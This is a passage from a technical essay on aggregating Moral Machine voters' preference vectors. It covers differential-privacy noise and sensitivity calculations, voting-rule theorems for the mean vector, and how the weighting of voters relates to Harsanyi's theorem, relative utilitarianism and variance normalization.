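With a norm bound of B = 2 and 200 voters, replacing one voter can change the weights of the mean vector by at most 0.02 in total. If no feature differs by more than 5 between two outcomes, the gap between their scores changes by at most 0.1, so one voter can reverse a decision only if the gap was 0.1 or less. With 1.3 million voters, the gap changes by at most about 0.000015. Without a norm bound, a single voter's vector could be arbitrarily long and change the mean by any amount.

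### Whether one vote can do as much as a whole voter

The table gives one record the same sensitivity as a whole voter, which is surprising when a voter has 13 records or more. The proof by Wang and colleagues uses the artificial voter with one informative vote, in which the chosen outcome is ahead by 1 on every feature. The voter's other difference vectors are almost zero. They argue that reversing the informative vote changes every weight from about B/d to about −B/d, for a total change of 2B.

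Every best vector before the reversal has non-negative weights that add up to B, and every best vector afterwards has non-positive weights that add up to −B. The distance between them is therefore 2B, even if the weights are unequal.

A more serious objection is that Moral Machine could not produce such a voter, because most of its features are counts, and counts differ by either zero or at least 1. It could not produce the informative record either, because if all 20 character counts differed by 1, the total would differ by 20.

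Whole-number features still allow a change of 2B, however, even with two ordinary votes. Take the voter who chose one child over one adult and three adults over one child. With B = 2, the estimate was 0.77 for an adult and 1.23 for a child. Now reverse only the second vote, so that the voter saves the child over the three adults. The best vector within the bound becomes −2 for an adult and 0 for a child, because this makes both gaps as large as the bound allows. The weights have moved by 2.77 + 1.23 = 4, which is exactly 2B. (The new vector is also a strange description of someone who twice saved a child, since it gives children no value and treats each surviving adult as a loss.)

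Collecting more votes from a voter may not reduce the effect of a single vote. Suppose a voter saves a man and a woman over a dog and a cat twelve times, then saves a man over a woman, and the outcomes are otherwise alike. The best vector puts all of B on "man", which gives every vote a gap of B, the largest possible. If the voter had saved the woman in the last dilemma, the best vector would put all of B on "woman". Changing that one vote therefore moves the estimate by 2B, whether the voter cast twelve earlier votes or twelve thousand.

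No single session includes twelve dilemmas between humans and pets, and most votes have less influence than this. Reversing the first vote of the two-vote voter moves the estimate by about 2.5 instead of 4. For a voter with hundreds of somewhat contradictory votes, reversing one would barely move it. But differential privacy has to cover every possible dataset, so the noise must be large enough for the worst case. With this estimator, hiding one vote takes as much Laplace noise as hiding the whole voter, so there is no reason to choose the weaker protection.

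### Why a penalty makes single votes matter less

The result is different if a penalty on length replaces the hard bound. Suppose the estimate maximises

log-likelihood(β) − (nλ/2) × (ℓ2 norm of β)²

where n is the number of records and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Assume the logistic model and difference vectors with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Each vote then contributes a slope of at most 1 to the log-likelihood, so replacing a record changes the total slope by at most 2. Because of the penalty, moving β by one unit changes the slope by at least nλ. The estimate can therefore move by at most 2/(nλ), which shrinks as records accumulate.

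This limit applies to the ℓ2 norm. With 23 features, the ℓ1 distance, which determines the Laplace noise, can be up to √23 (about 4.8) times as large.

| Records per voter | Largest ℓ1 change from one record, penalty with λ = 0.1 | Largest ℓ1 change from one record, norm bound B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 4 |

With this penalty, someone who played one session would need more noise than under the norm bound, while someone with 100 records would need about a quarter as much. This advantage applies only to record-level privacy, because replacing all of a voter's records changes the slope by up to 2n, which makes the limit 2/λ regardless of the number of records.

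Cai and colleagues use a similar penalty, as do Xia and Gu (2026) in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*. Both add a random linear term to the function that the estimate optimises, rather than adding noise to the finished estimate. Xia and Gu trace this technique, called objective perturbation, to Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011). It suits the logistic model better than the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the slope for a badly mispredicted vote grows without limit as the gap widens. This violates one of Cai and colleagues' conditions on the model.

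### How large the noise is

Suppose B = 2, ε = 1, and there are 23 features. A trusted aggregator adds Laplace noise with a scale of 4/N to each weight of the average. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so with 200 voters the standard deviation is 0.028. If each voter adds the noise instead, the scale is 4 and the standard deviation is 5.7. Averaging 200 noisy vectors divides that standard deviation by √200, which leaves 0.4.

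These numbers have to be compared with the weights. The mean vector's ℓ1 norm is at most 2, so the average absolute value of its 23 weights is at most 2/23, or about 0.087. If voters disagree, their weights partly cancel and this average is smaller.

The last column of the next table shows roughly how often the noisy vector would pick the same outcome as the exact one, for pairs of outcomes whose difference vectors point in random directions. The figures are for the best case, in which the weights use the whole bound, and assume that the weights are spread evenly.

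| Who adds the noise | Voters | Standard deviation per weight | Same choice as without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aggregator | 200 | 0.028 | 90% |
| Each voter | 200 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Trusted aggregator | 1.3 million | 0.000004 | Almost 100% |
| Each voter | 1.3 million | 0.005 | 98% |

With 200 voters who don't trust the aggregator, the noisy vector is only slightly better than a coin toss. The noise shrinks to the size of the average weight with about 4,200 such voters, compared with 65 if voters trust the aggregator. For the full Moral Machine population, the noise reduces accuracy only slightly, even without that trust.

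The average error can be small even when one weight has a large error. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a trusted aggregator, every weight is within (2B/(Nε)) × ln(d/γ) of its exact value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 voters and a 95% probability, this limit is 0.12, which is larger than the average weight. The weight of a feature that matters little to voters could therefore easily have the wrong sign.

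The noise and the largest possible weights are both proportional to B, so lowering B doesn't reduce the noise relative to those weights. Lowering B does help if many voters' estimated vectors are already short, because it reduces the noise without changing those vectors. But a very low B distorts the ratios between weights, as it did for the two-vote voter who seemed to prefer adults at B = 0.5. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was highest when B was around 2 or 3. The guarantee applies to a B fixed in advance, so anyone who tunes B on real votes would have to account for the information this reveals.

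### Adding noise to the likelihood

Because Laplace noise on each voter's vector does so much damage, Wang and colleagues propose a third method for voters who want to protect single records from an untrusted aggregator. It adds noise to the function that the estimate maximises, using a technique called the functional mechanism:

1. Scale the features, as described earlier, so that the ℓ2 norm of V is at most 1.
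2. Replace log Φ(t) with a quadratic that matches it near zero, −0.69 + √(2/π) t − t²/π.
3. Substitute β·V for t and add up the quadratics for all the voter's records.
4. Add Laplace noise to every coefficient of the resulting function of β.
5. Find the β that maximises the noisy function.

The sensitivity is the most that the coefficients can change in total when one record is replaced. A record adds √(2/π) × V_k to the coefficient of each weight β_k. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the entries of V add up to at most √d, so these terms contribute at most √(2d/π). The squares and products of weights have coefficients built from V_k × V_l / π. Their absolute values add up to the square of the previous sum divided by π, which is at most d/π. Replacing a record removes one set of terms and adds another, so

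sensitivity ≤ 2 × (√(2d/π) + d/π)

For 23 features, this is 2 × (3.83 + 7.32), or about 22.3. The limit on the features replaces the norm bound B in the formula.

The approximation is poor for large gaps, because the quadratic peaks at a gap of about 1.25 and then falls, while the true log-likelihood keeps rising. The quadratic therefore penalises predictions that are too confident. Separable votes are less of a problem as a result, because fitting the quadratic doesn't push any gap towards infinity. But for a voter with fewer records than features, the quadratic is still flat in the directions that leave every gap unchanged.

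At ε = 1, the noise also almost always leaves the function without a maximum. A quadratic in 23 weights has a single highest point only if the coefficients of all 23 squared weights are negative. A voter's 13 records contribute at most 13/π, or 4.1, to these coefficients in total, while the noise on each one has a standard deviation of about 31.5. Their signs are therefore close to 23 coin tosses, and the chance that all of them are negative is less than one in a million. Otherwise the noisy function rises without limit, a case that Wang and colleagues' algorithm does not handle. Limiting the weights or stopping early would produce a finite vector, but its direction would depend mostly on the noise.

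The protection is also weaker than voter-level protection with the same ε, because it covers only one record. If a voter has 13 records and the noise stays the same, the ε for the whole voter is 13 times as large. A record-level ε of 1 becomes a voter-level ε of 13, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 440,000.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated voters and on 200 real voters from Moral Machine, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 10. The simulated voters had 10 features and usually 50 records each. They measured accuracy as the share of test cases in which the noisy vector and the true one lead to the same outcome.

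In both datasets, noise added by a trusted aggregator did the least harm, followed by noise on the likelihood, and noise on each voter's vector did the most. Accuracy rose with ε and with the number of voters. In the simulations, accuracy also rose with the number of records per voter, while more features made the two better methods less accurate.

The comparison between the two methods for untrusted aggregators isn't quite fair, because adding noise to each voter's vector protects all of that voter's records, whereas adding noise to the likelihood protects only one record. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that record-level privacy is weaker. To give the Moral Machine voters the same voter-level protection, the likelihood method would need 13 times as much noise.

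They also let voters choose their own ε with the likelihood method. By default, 54% of the simulated voters were "conservative" and chose small values, 36% were "moderate", and 10% were "liberal" and used an ε of 1. Accuracy fell as the conservative share grew from 10% to 60%, so voters who choose a small ε make the shared result less reliable for everyone.

Wang and colleagues express the accuracy of their private methods as a percentage of the original system's accuracy without noise. They report that the two better methods exceed 80% when ε is above 0.3 and 90% when it is above 1. The original system's accuracy is 92.4% on simulated data, with 50 voters and 100 records each, and 98.2% on data from 200 Moral Machine voters with 13 records each.

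Both baselines match figures that Noothigattu and colleagues obtained in different tests. Their 92.4% came from 20 simulated voters rather than 50, and from choices among five outcomes. For their 98.2%, they used all 1.3 million Moral Machine voters, drew 3,000 pairs of outcomes, and checked whether the mean vector picked the same winner as a vote among the individual fitted models. That test measures what is lost by averaging the models, not how well 13 votes reveal a person's preferences.

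If Wang and colleagues copied these figures, their ratios don't measure how much accuracy is lost by adding noise for privacy. The proper baseline is the same estimator run on the same voters without noise. The real voters' true vectors are unknown, so their noisy vectors were presumably compared with noise-free estimates. In that case, the accuracy without noise would be 100% by definition, and the raw accuracies would already show the loss.

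### Protecting people or single comparisons

More recent work on private preference learning has mostly dealt with rankings and language models, where deciding what to protect matters more. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) argue that hiding only which answer a person preferred is often not enough, because the prompt can also reveal private information. In their example, a user asking about medication mentions their age, job, region and Parkinson's disease. Cho and Sun therefore protect the prompt, both answers and the choice together.

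On Moral Machine, the software generates the dilemmas, so the choice is the only private part of a record. But hiding only the choice would not reduce the noise that Wang and colleagues need, because in both examples above where one record moved the estimate by 2B, only the choice changed.

Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. Anything computed from a private result without using the data again stays private, so later training steps need no added noise. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same property to generate artificial preference data that developers can reuse for several models. A car could apply a noisy mean vector to any number of dilemmas without revealing more about the voters.

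Protecting everything a person submits is harder than protecting a single comparison. Qi and colleagues guarantee privacy for single survey labels and note that covering all n records from one respondent multiplies ε by n. Even for single labels, their most accurate method did best at ε = 16, where it adds practically no noise. The method randomly changes some labels, but even at ε = 9, where it adds more noise, it changes fewer than one in 2,000 labels on a four-point scale.

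Cai and colleagues compared protecting a person with protecting a single comparison when everybody shares one set of scores for the items being ranked. If each person makes L comparisons, protecting the person requires L times the noise scale needed to protect one comparison. In Wang and colleagues' table, by contrast, the two sensitivities are equal. One vote can determine a voter's whole vector when each voter is fitted separately with a hard bound, but it is only a small part of the evidence when everyone's votes go into a single fit with a penalty.

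With m people and n items, the largest error in any score is then, up to a constant factor, at most

√(n log n / m) + n log n / (mε)

The first term is the statistical error, and the second is the error added by protecting privacy. Cai and colleagues prove that no private method can do better by more than a constant factor. The privacy error shrinks faster than the statistical error as more people join, so it becomes negligible in a large enough group.

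Their simpler method, which adds noise to the number of comparisons each item wins, seems to add too little noise to protect a whole voter. To protect one comparison, they set the noise scale at 2/ε, because replacing that comparison can take a win from one item and give a win to another. To protect all L of a voter's comparisons, they set it at L/ε. By the same reasoning it should be 2L/ε, since replacing all L can remove L wins and add L others. A scale of L/ε would then guarantee only 2ε-differential privacy, which is weaker than the intended ε.

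Xia and Gu add confidence intervals for scores and ranks to the ranking work and apply them to language models judged on creative writing. Their data show which model won each pairing but not who judged it, so the guarantee covers comparisons rather than judges.

If voters don't trust the aggregator, they can flip some of their votes at random before sending them. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for people who vote many times. If a person casts m votes under a total privacy budget of ε, each vote can use only ε/m. With 13 votes and ε = 1, a voter would report each vote truthfully only 51.9% of the time. For a fixed number of people, the upper bound on error grows with √m, so collecting more votes from each person weakens the guarantee, although in theory the lowest achievable error should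 fall as people vote more.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to that limit with a method for a trusted aggregator. At each training step, the method averages the corrections from each person's votes, discards people whose averages lie far from the others, and adds noise scaled to how tightly the rest cluster. GPT-4 judged the summaries in a test on Reddit posts with 1,800 users and 50 votes each. At ε = 3, every private method lost to the model it started from more often than it won. At ε = 8, the new method won 63% of the time with the smaller of two models.

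This approach may be unsuitable for moral votes. It assumes that everyone shares the same underlying preferences, so that people's averages differ mainly by chance. When it removes outliers, it always drops anyone whose average is close to the averages of fewer than half the sampled users, so it could exclude people with unusual moral views. It might also fail to run at all on a population split into several camps, because the users' averages might not cluster tightly enough.

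Releasing less detail also reduces the noise. In *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate the sensitivity of a person's judgments of m chatbot answers at three levels of detail. It is m² for numerical scores, 2(m − 1) for a ranking, and 2 for a list of the answers in the preferred group. For eight answers, that is 64, 14 and 2. Their method releases only the preferred group, but it uses the full ranking, which stays on the person's device, to make errors more likely for middling answers than for the best and worst. Voters in Wang and colleagues' system send the aggregator 23 exact weights plus noise, which is at the detailed end of this scale.

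The choice between a mean and a median can also affect how much noise is needed. For n answers between L and U, Qi and colleagues show that replacing one answer moves the mean by at most (U − L)/n. The median can jump from L to U if n is odd and the answers are split almost evenly between the two extremes. In their experiments, models trained on medians did as well as or better than models trained on means. The noise came from randomly changing labels, and its amount depended only on ε and the number of options, so the mean's lower sensitivity gave it no advantage. If the noise has to scale with the sensitivity, as it does when Laplace noise is added to a mean vector, replacing the mean with a median could require far more noise.

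## Averaging the vectors and what gives each voter weight

To defend averaging the voters' vectors, Noothigattu and colleagues give a proposition about the average and a theorem about the voting rules a car could apply afterwards.

### The case for the mean vector

Noothigattu and colleagues came to average the voters' weights as an approximation to another goal. Because of the noise, each voter's model gives a probability to every possible ranking of a set of outcomes. Averaging these probabilities across voters produces what they call the mean profile, in which every voter counts equally. Ideally, they would have found the one vector whose ranking probabilities come closest to the mean profile. But these probabilities have no explicit formula in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and they saw no straightforward way to find that vector, so they used the voters' scores as a proxy.

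Each noisy score has a variance of 1/2. If N voters' scores for an outcome x are independent, their average is normal with variance 1/(2N) and mean β̄·x, where β̄ is the mean vector. The proposition measures how well a single model with vector β stands in for this average, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Working it out gives

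KL divergence = (β̄·x − β·x)² + a constant

The first term is zero when β = β̄, whatever the outcome x, so the mean vector is the best choice for every outcome.

The constant remains. An average over 1.3 million voters has almost no noise, while the summary model still has the noise of a single voter. This makes the summary model look far less certain than the average it replaces but doesn't change which outcome scores highest.

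### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The summary model still produces a spread of rankings, so the car needs a rule for picking a winner from them. Social choice theory offers many rules, and they can disagree about the same rankings. The theorem covers rules with three properties:

- Anonymity: the rule ignores who holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all outcomes alike.
- Monotonicity: moving a winning outcome up in some rankings never makes it lose, and never lets a losing outcome win.

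Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality (most first-place rankings), the Borda count and Copeland's rule (most head-to-head wins). Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if all the rankings come from one Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, the outcome with the highest score before noise wins or ties for first under every such rule. The car therefore only has to compute these scores and choose the outcome with the highest one.

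The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Outcome A swap-dominates B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which is easiest to follow as 100 rankings:

| Ranking with A above B | Number | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 | B, A, C | 35 |
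| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | C, B, A | 0 |

A swap-dominates B, because no number on the right exceeds the one on its left. Suppose a rule with the three properties made B win and A lose. Changing the ten rankings in the last row from C, A, B to C, B, A only moves B up and A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new set of rankings is the original one with A and B exchanged, so by neutrality A now wins. This is a contradiction, so B cannot win unless A does.

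In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the noise has the same distribution for every outcome, so an outcome with a higher score before noise swap-dominates one with a lower score. The top-scoring outcome therefore swap-dominates all the others.

The same 100 rankings illustrate a property called stability. A rule is stable if, whenever some outcomes are removed and at least one winner remains, the remaining winners are exactly the ones that win the new vote. Under plurality, A and B tie with 45 first places each. If C is removed, the ten people who ranked C first support A, which beats B by 55 to 45. Removing a losing outcome breaks the tie, so plurality is not stable here. The Borda count gives A 135 points, B 125 and C 40, so A wins with or without C. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the Borda count and Copeland's rule are always stable when the rankings come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller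 or Plackett-Luce model. Without stability, a car that faces many different sets of outcomes could make glaringly inconsistent choices.

### Where the disagreement went

The theorem says nothing about rankings that come from many different models, which is what a population of voters has. Suppose nine voters consider three outcomes: saving three adults, saving two adults and two children, or saving three children. Ignoring noise, their weights on adults and children give these rankings:

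| Voters | Weights (adult, child) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 0) | Three adults, mixed group, three children |
| 3 | (0, 1) | Three children, mixed group, three adults |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.7) | Mixed group, three children, three adults |

Plurality picks the three adults, with four of the nine first-place votes. The Borda count and Copeland's rule pick the mixed group, which wins both of its head-to-head contests.

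The mean vector is about (0.58, 0.49), which gives the adults a score of 1.7, the mixed group 2.1 and the children 1.5. The mixed group now wins under every rule the theorem covers, including plurality, but only because each rule is applied to one averaged voter instead of nine people who disagree.

Tripling the weights of the first four voters to (3, 0) changes nobody's ranking, so each voting rule gives the same answer as before when applied to the nine rankings. But the mean vector becomes (1.47, 0.49), and the three adults win by 4.4 to 3.9. Under the theorem, the choice of voting rule doesn't matter because the ethical decision is made in the averaging step, where the lengths of the vectors affect the result.

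Stability also depends on the averaging. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five outcomes X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. For each pair of voters, one from each half, the Borda count gives X six points and Y five, so X wins. If only X, Y and W are available, Y beats X by three points to two, even though the Borda count is always stable after averaging.

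The proposition also leaves open whether averaging is right. Scores are weighted sums, so anyone who accepts the average score as the target gets the average vector, but the average score may not be a good substitute for the mean profile. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of a few models instead, which might be more accurate. But the theorem would no longer apply to the mixture, and the designers would again have to choose a voting rule.

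### How well the mean vector matches a vote among the models

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the proxy on the fitted vectors of all 1.3 million Moral Machine voters. Computing the full mean profile would have taken too long, so they estimated it by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing one ranking from that voter's model. They then compared the Borda winner of these rankings with the outcome that scores highest under the mean vector.

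With two outcomes to choose from, this gave the 98.2% agreement mentioned earlier, or roughly 54 disagreements in 3,000 cases. Agreement fell gradually as the number of outcomes grew, to 95.1% with ten, or roughly 147 disagreements in 3,000. A random pick from ten outcomes would match only 10% of the time, so the proxy works very well by this measure.

In simulations with known vectors, agreement rose with the number of voters to as much as 93.9% with five outcomes, and it reached 96.2% with three. These populations suit the mean vector because each voter's vector was drawn from a normal distribution around a common centre. When vectors scatter symmetrically around their mean, the gaps they give any pair of outcomes also scatter symmetrically around the mean vector's gap, so at least half the voters prefer the outcome that the mean vector ranks higher. The results could be very different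 in a population split between a large camp with short vectors and a small one with long vectors, which the simulations did not include.

The Moral Machine result is better evidence, because nobody imposed symmetry on those vectors. It suggests that differences in length seldom changed the winner. But Noothigattu and colleagues report only overall agreement, which could be high because many dilemmas were easy ones on which most of the fitted models agreed. It doesn't show that the mean vector does well on the contested dilemmas.

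The test compares models with models, so the mean vector and the vote among the models can agree perfectly and both be wrong about what people would choose. To check this, researchers would have to compare the mean vector's choices with the majority of actual votes on the same dilemmas. Most Moral Machine dilemmas have too few votes for that, but some have enough; Agrawal and colleagues found one that 649 people had judged.

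### Length as voting weight

The mean vector's gap between two outcomes equals the average of the voters' gaps:

β̄·V = (β₁·V + β₂·V + … + β_N·V) / N

Each voter's weight in this sum is proportional to the length of their vector, so a voter whose vector is twice as long as another's counts twice as much.

Suppose three voters are choosing between saving one adult and saving one child, so V is (1, −1) for saving the adult. Two voters care only about adults and have the vector (0.5, 0). The third cares only about children and has the vector (0, 2). The mean vector is (0.33, 0.67), which gives a gap of −0.33, so the child is saved even though two of the three voters prefer to save the adult. Outvoting the third voter would take five voters with the vector (0.5, 0).

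| | Original vectors | All vectors doubled | All vectors set to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for each of the first two voters | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap for the third voter | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Gap for the mean vector | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the adult in the mean profile | 47% | 56% | 61% |
| Outcome picked by the mean vector | Child | Child | Adult |

Scaling all three voters' vectors to the same length reverses the decision. In the first column, the mean profile also favours the child, because the first two voters are nearly undecided. When all the vectors double in length, the mean profile switches to the adult, but the mean vector still favours the child. A voter's support for an outcome in the profile can't exceed 100%, whereas their contribution to the mean vector grows without limit as their own vector gets longer.

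There is a case for letting length count, because if the first two voters really are close to indifferent, they lose little when the child is saved, whereas the third would lose a lot if the child were not. But the food-donation and kidney studies showed that consistency in voting isn't the same as strength of feeling. The earlier pair of voters both valued a child at two adults, but one followed that trade-off nine times out of ten in each dilemma and the other only six times out of ten. Their vectors point in the same direction, and the first is five times as long, so it has five times the influence.

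For people who played a single session, vector length is even harder to justify as a weight. Their votes are usually separable, so the program's stopping rule or the norm bound determines the length. Under the bound used by Wang and colleagues, these voters all have an ℓ1 norm of exactly B, which seems to treat them equally.

Giving every voter's vector the same ℓ1 norm, B, doesn't give the voters quite equal weight. Suppose B = 2, and one voter puts all of it on a single feature while another spreads it evenly over 23 features, with a weight of about 0.087 on each. The first vector has a Euclidean length of 2, and the second has a length of √23 × 0.087, or about 0.42. The next table compares the two vectors' gaps in three kinds of dilemma, first with equal ℓ1 norms and then with equal Euclidean lengths.

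| Difference between the two outcomes | Single-issue voter, ℓ1 norm 2 | Spread-out voter, ℓ1 norm 2 | Single-issue voter, Euclidean length 1 | Spread-out voter, Euclidean length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the single issue, 0 on everything else | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 on every feature, all in the voter's favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 1 on every feature, in random directions (typical size of gap) | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |

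If voters' vectors have equal ℓ1 norms, a spread-out voter can match a single-issue voter's influence only when every feature favors the same option. In a dilemma about the single issue alone, it takes 24 spread-out voters to outvote one single-issue voter. If the vectors instead have equal Euclidean lengths, it takes five, and the two kinds of voter have the same typical influence across dilemmas with random differences.

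Real dilemmas can widen the imbalance, because the features are mostly counts of up to five. In the earlier dilemma between five girls and one man, a single-issue voter's gap can reach 10, while the spread-out voter's gap from the character counts and the total is only about 0.7. Since an ℓ1 bound tends to push weights to zero when votes are few, some voters may look single-issue only because of the estimation method, and the same bound then gives them extra influence.

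### The missing unit in Harsanyi's theorem

Economists call this difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. A person's choices can show which outcomes they prefer, and their choices between gambles can show how far apart those outcomes are on their own scale, but neither shows how one person's scale compares with another's.

The classic argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a modern statement of the theorem. Assume that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences do too. Assume also that if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and that society strictly prefers it if at least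 one person does. Then society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

social utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N + a constant

The weights are positive and unique if, for each person, there is some pair of gambles that only that person has a preference between. But they are unique only once we have chosen a scale for each utility function, because doubling u₁ and halving w₁ leaves society's ranking the same. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) lists this among the main objections of the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the weights have no meaning independent of the utility functions. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that weights and utilities can often be separated, but only by giving up the expected utility framework.

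*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) defends Harsanyi's theorem by treating the weights as constants with their own units, somewhat like an exchange rate that converts dollars into euros. On this view, the theorem makes sense without interpersonal comparisons. But it doesn't provide the weights, so anyone averaging preference vectors has to choose them.

Moral Machine offered its visitors no gambles, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their vectors, but the algebra is the same. Averaging the vectors gives everyone a weight of 1/N, with each person's scores measured in units of that person's own noise. According to Karni and Weymark, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Francis Edgeworth similarly took the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit that was the same for everybody. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a difference that a voter acts on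 three times out of four corresponds to a gap of 0.67 for every voter, so averaging the raw vectors counts everyone's barely noticeable differences equally.

Researchers can estimate this unit from choices alone, but using it gives more weight to people who distinguish more finely between outcomes and to people who apply a crude rule without hesitation. Measuring it also takes many votes per person.

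### Scaling everyone from zero to one

A well-known alternative is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then add them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only method that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same method from simpler conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences and treat everybody symmetrically. The exchange rate between two people must depend only on their own preferences, and changes confined to redundant outcomes must not affect it. Limiting the exchange rate to the two people's own preferences rules out giving extra weight to people because their views are unusual, which might otherwise protect a minority.

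Karni and Weymark start from impartiality. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by the equivalent change in the chance of getting that person's best outcome instead of the worst. If switching options is like raising that chance from 30% to 50%, the strength is 0.2. Suppose two people disagree with equal strength s and everybody else is indifferent. Impartiality requires society to be indifferent as well. In Harsanyi's formula, this means

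w₁s − w₂s = 0

so the two weights must be equal. The same argument works for every pair of people, as long as each has some preference that nobody else shares.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They regard this as an ethical choice, following the economist Lionel Robbins. The choice seems easier to accept for moral votes, because voters are judging what should happen to strangers, not reporting their own well-being. One could think each person's moral opinion deserves equal weight without believing that everyone feels equally strongly.

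Giving every voter's vector the same ℓ1 norm amounts to zero-to-one scaling, at least when each feature of an outcome can take any value from 0 to 1. A voter's best outcome has every feature with a positive weight at 1 and every feature with a negative weight at 0, and their worst outcome has the reverse. The scores of these two outcomes differ by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm. When Wang and colleagues bound the ℓ1 norm and separable voters all reach the bound, the result is a version of relative utilitarianism.

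The method's main weakness is that it depends on extreme outcomes. For example, if one voter scores X at 1 and Y at 0, and another does the reverse, their preferences cancel out. Suppose a new outcome Z is then added, which the first voter scores at −4 and the second at 0.5. The first voter's range grows from 1 to 5, so their rescaled preference for X over Y shrinks from 1 to 0.2, while the second voter's preference for Y over X stays at 1. Y now wins, although neither voter has changed their mind about X or Y and neither ranks Z first.

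This violates Arrow's condition that only people's preferences between X and Y should affect society's choice between them. Dhillon and Mertens deliberately drop the part of the condition that prevents society from responding to how strong those preferences are. Measuring that strength requires looking at how people compare X and Y with other outcomes. This is a good objection to Arrow's condition as a general principle, but a designer still has to decide which extreme outcomes to include. For example, Moral Machine's limit of five characters per side, which restricts how extreme its outcomes can be, was a choice about the website.

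Others object to the choice of endpoints. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the zero-to-one rule is the only way to compare preferences between people, and that it is unfair. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* disputes his argument for the first claim. Sen had already described an equally symmetric rule, which gives the worst outcome 0 and makes the utilities of all outcomes add to 1.

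### Giving everyone the same variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising the variance of each person's scores instead of the range. They mostly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against one another, but they also intend the method for comparisons between people. A voter's preference vector resembles both cases, since it is a small moral theory held by one person.

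They aim to give each theory "equal say", and argue that zero-to-one scaling fails to do this when one theory sorts nearly all options into two categories and another gives most options middling scores with a few extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Zero-to-one scaling makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie must then tell a murderer the truth about where her family is, even if her confidence in the second theory is far below 1%.

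Single-issue voters resemble the theory with two categories. Suppose each of the 23 features is either 0 or 1 at random. A voter who puts a weight of 2 on one feature gives every outcome a score of either 0 or 2. A voter who spreads the same total weight evenly over all 23 features can also give scores from 0 to 2, but about 95% of them lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The first voter's scores have a standard deviation almost five times as large. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, equalising the variance means giving every vector the same Euclidean length. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* assumes in its model of averaging that every reported vector has a Euclidean length of 1.

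In one of their two formal arguments, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat a person's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A person who scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure influence by the distance to the nearest point where all scores are equal. With Euclidean distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. Adding up absolute differences instead gives a measure proportional to the average distance from the median score, and taking the largest difference gives half the range, which leads back to zero-to-one scaling. (These distances are between lists of scores, not lists of weights.) They find Euclidean distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but concede that it isn't obviously correct here.

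The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If one more voter joins a large electorate whose decisions could go either way, the chance that this voter tips a close decision between two outcomes is proportional to the gap between the voter's scores for them. The voter's gain from tipping it is also proportional to the gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the square of the gap. Averaging the squares over all pairs of outcomes gives a multiple of the variance. By this measure, the single-issue voter with an ℓ1 norm of 2 has 23 times the influence of the spread-out voter. If only the chance of tipping the decision counts, the argument supports equalising the average absolute gap instead.

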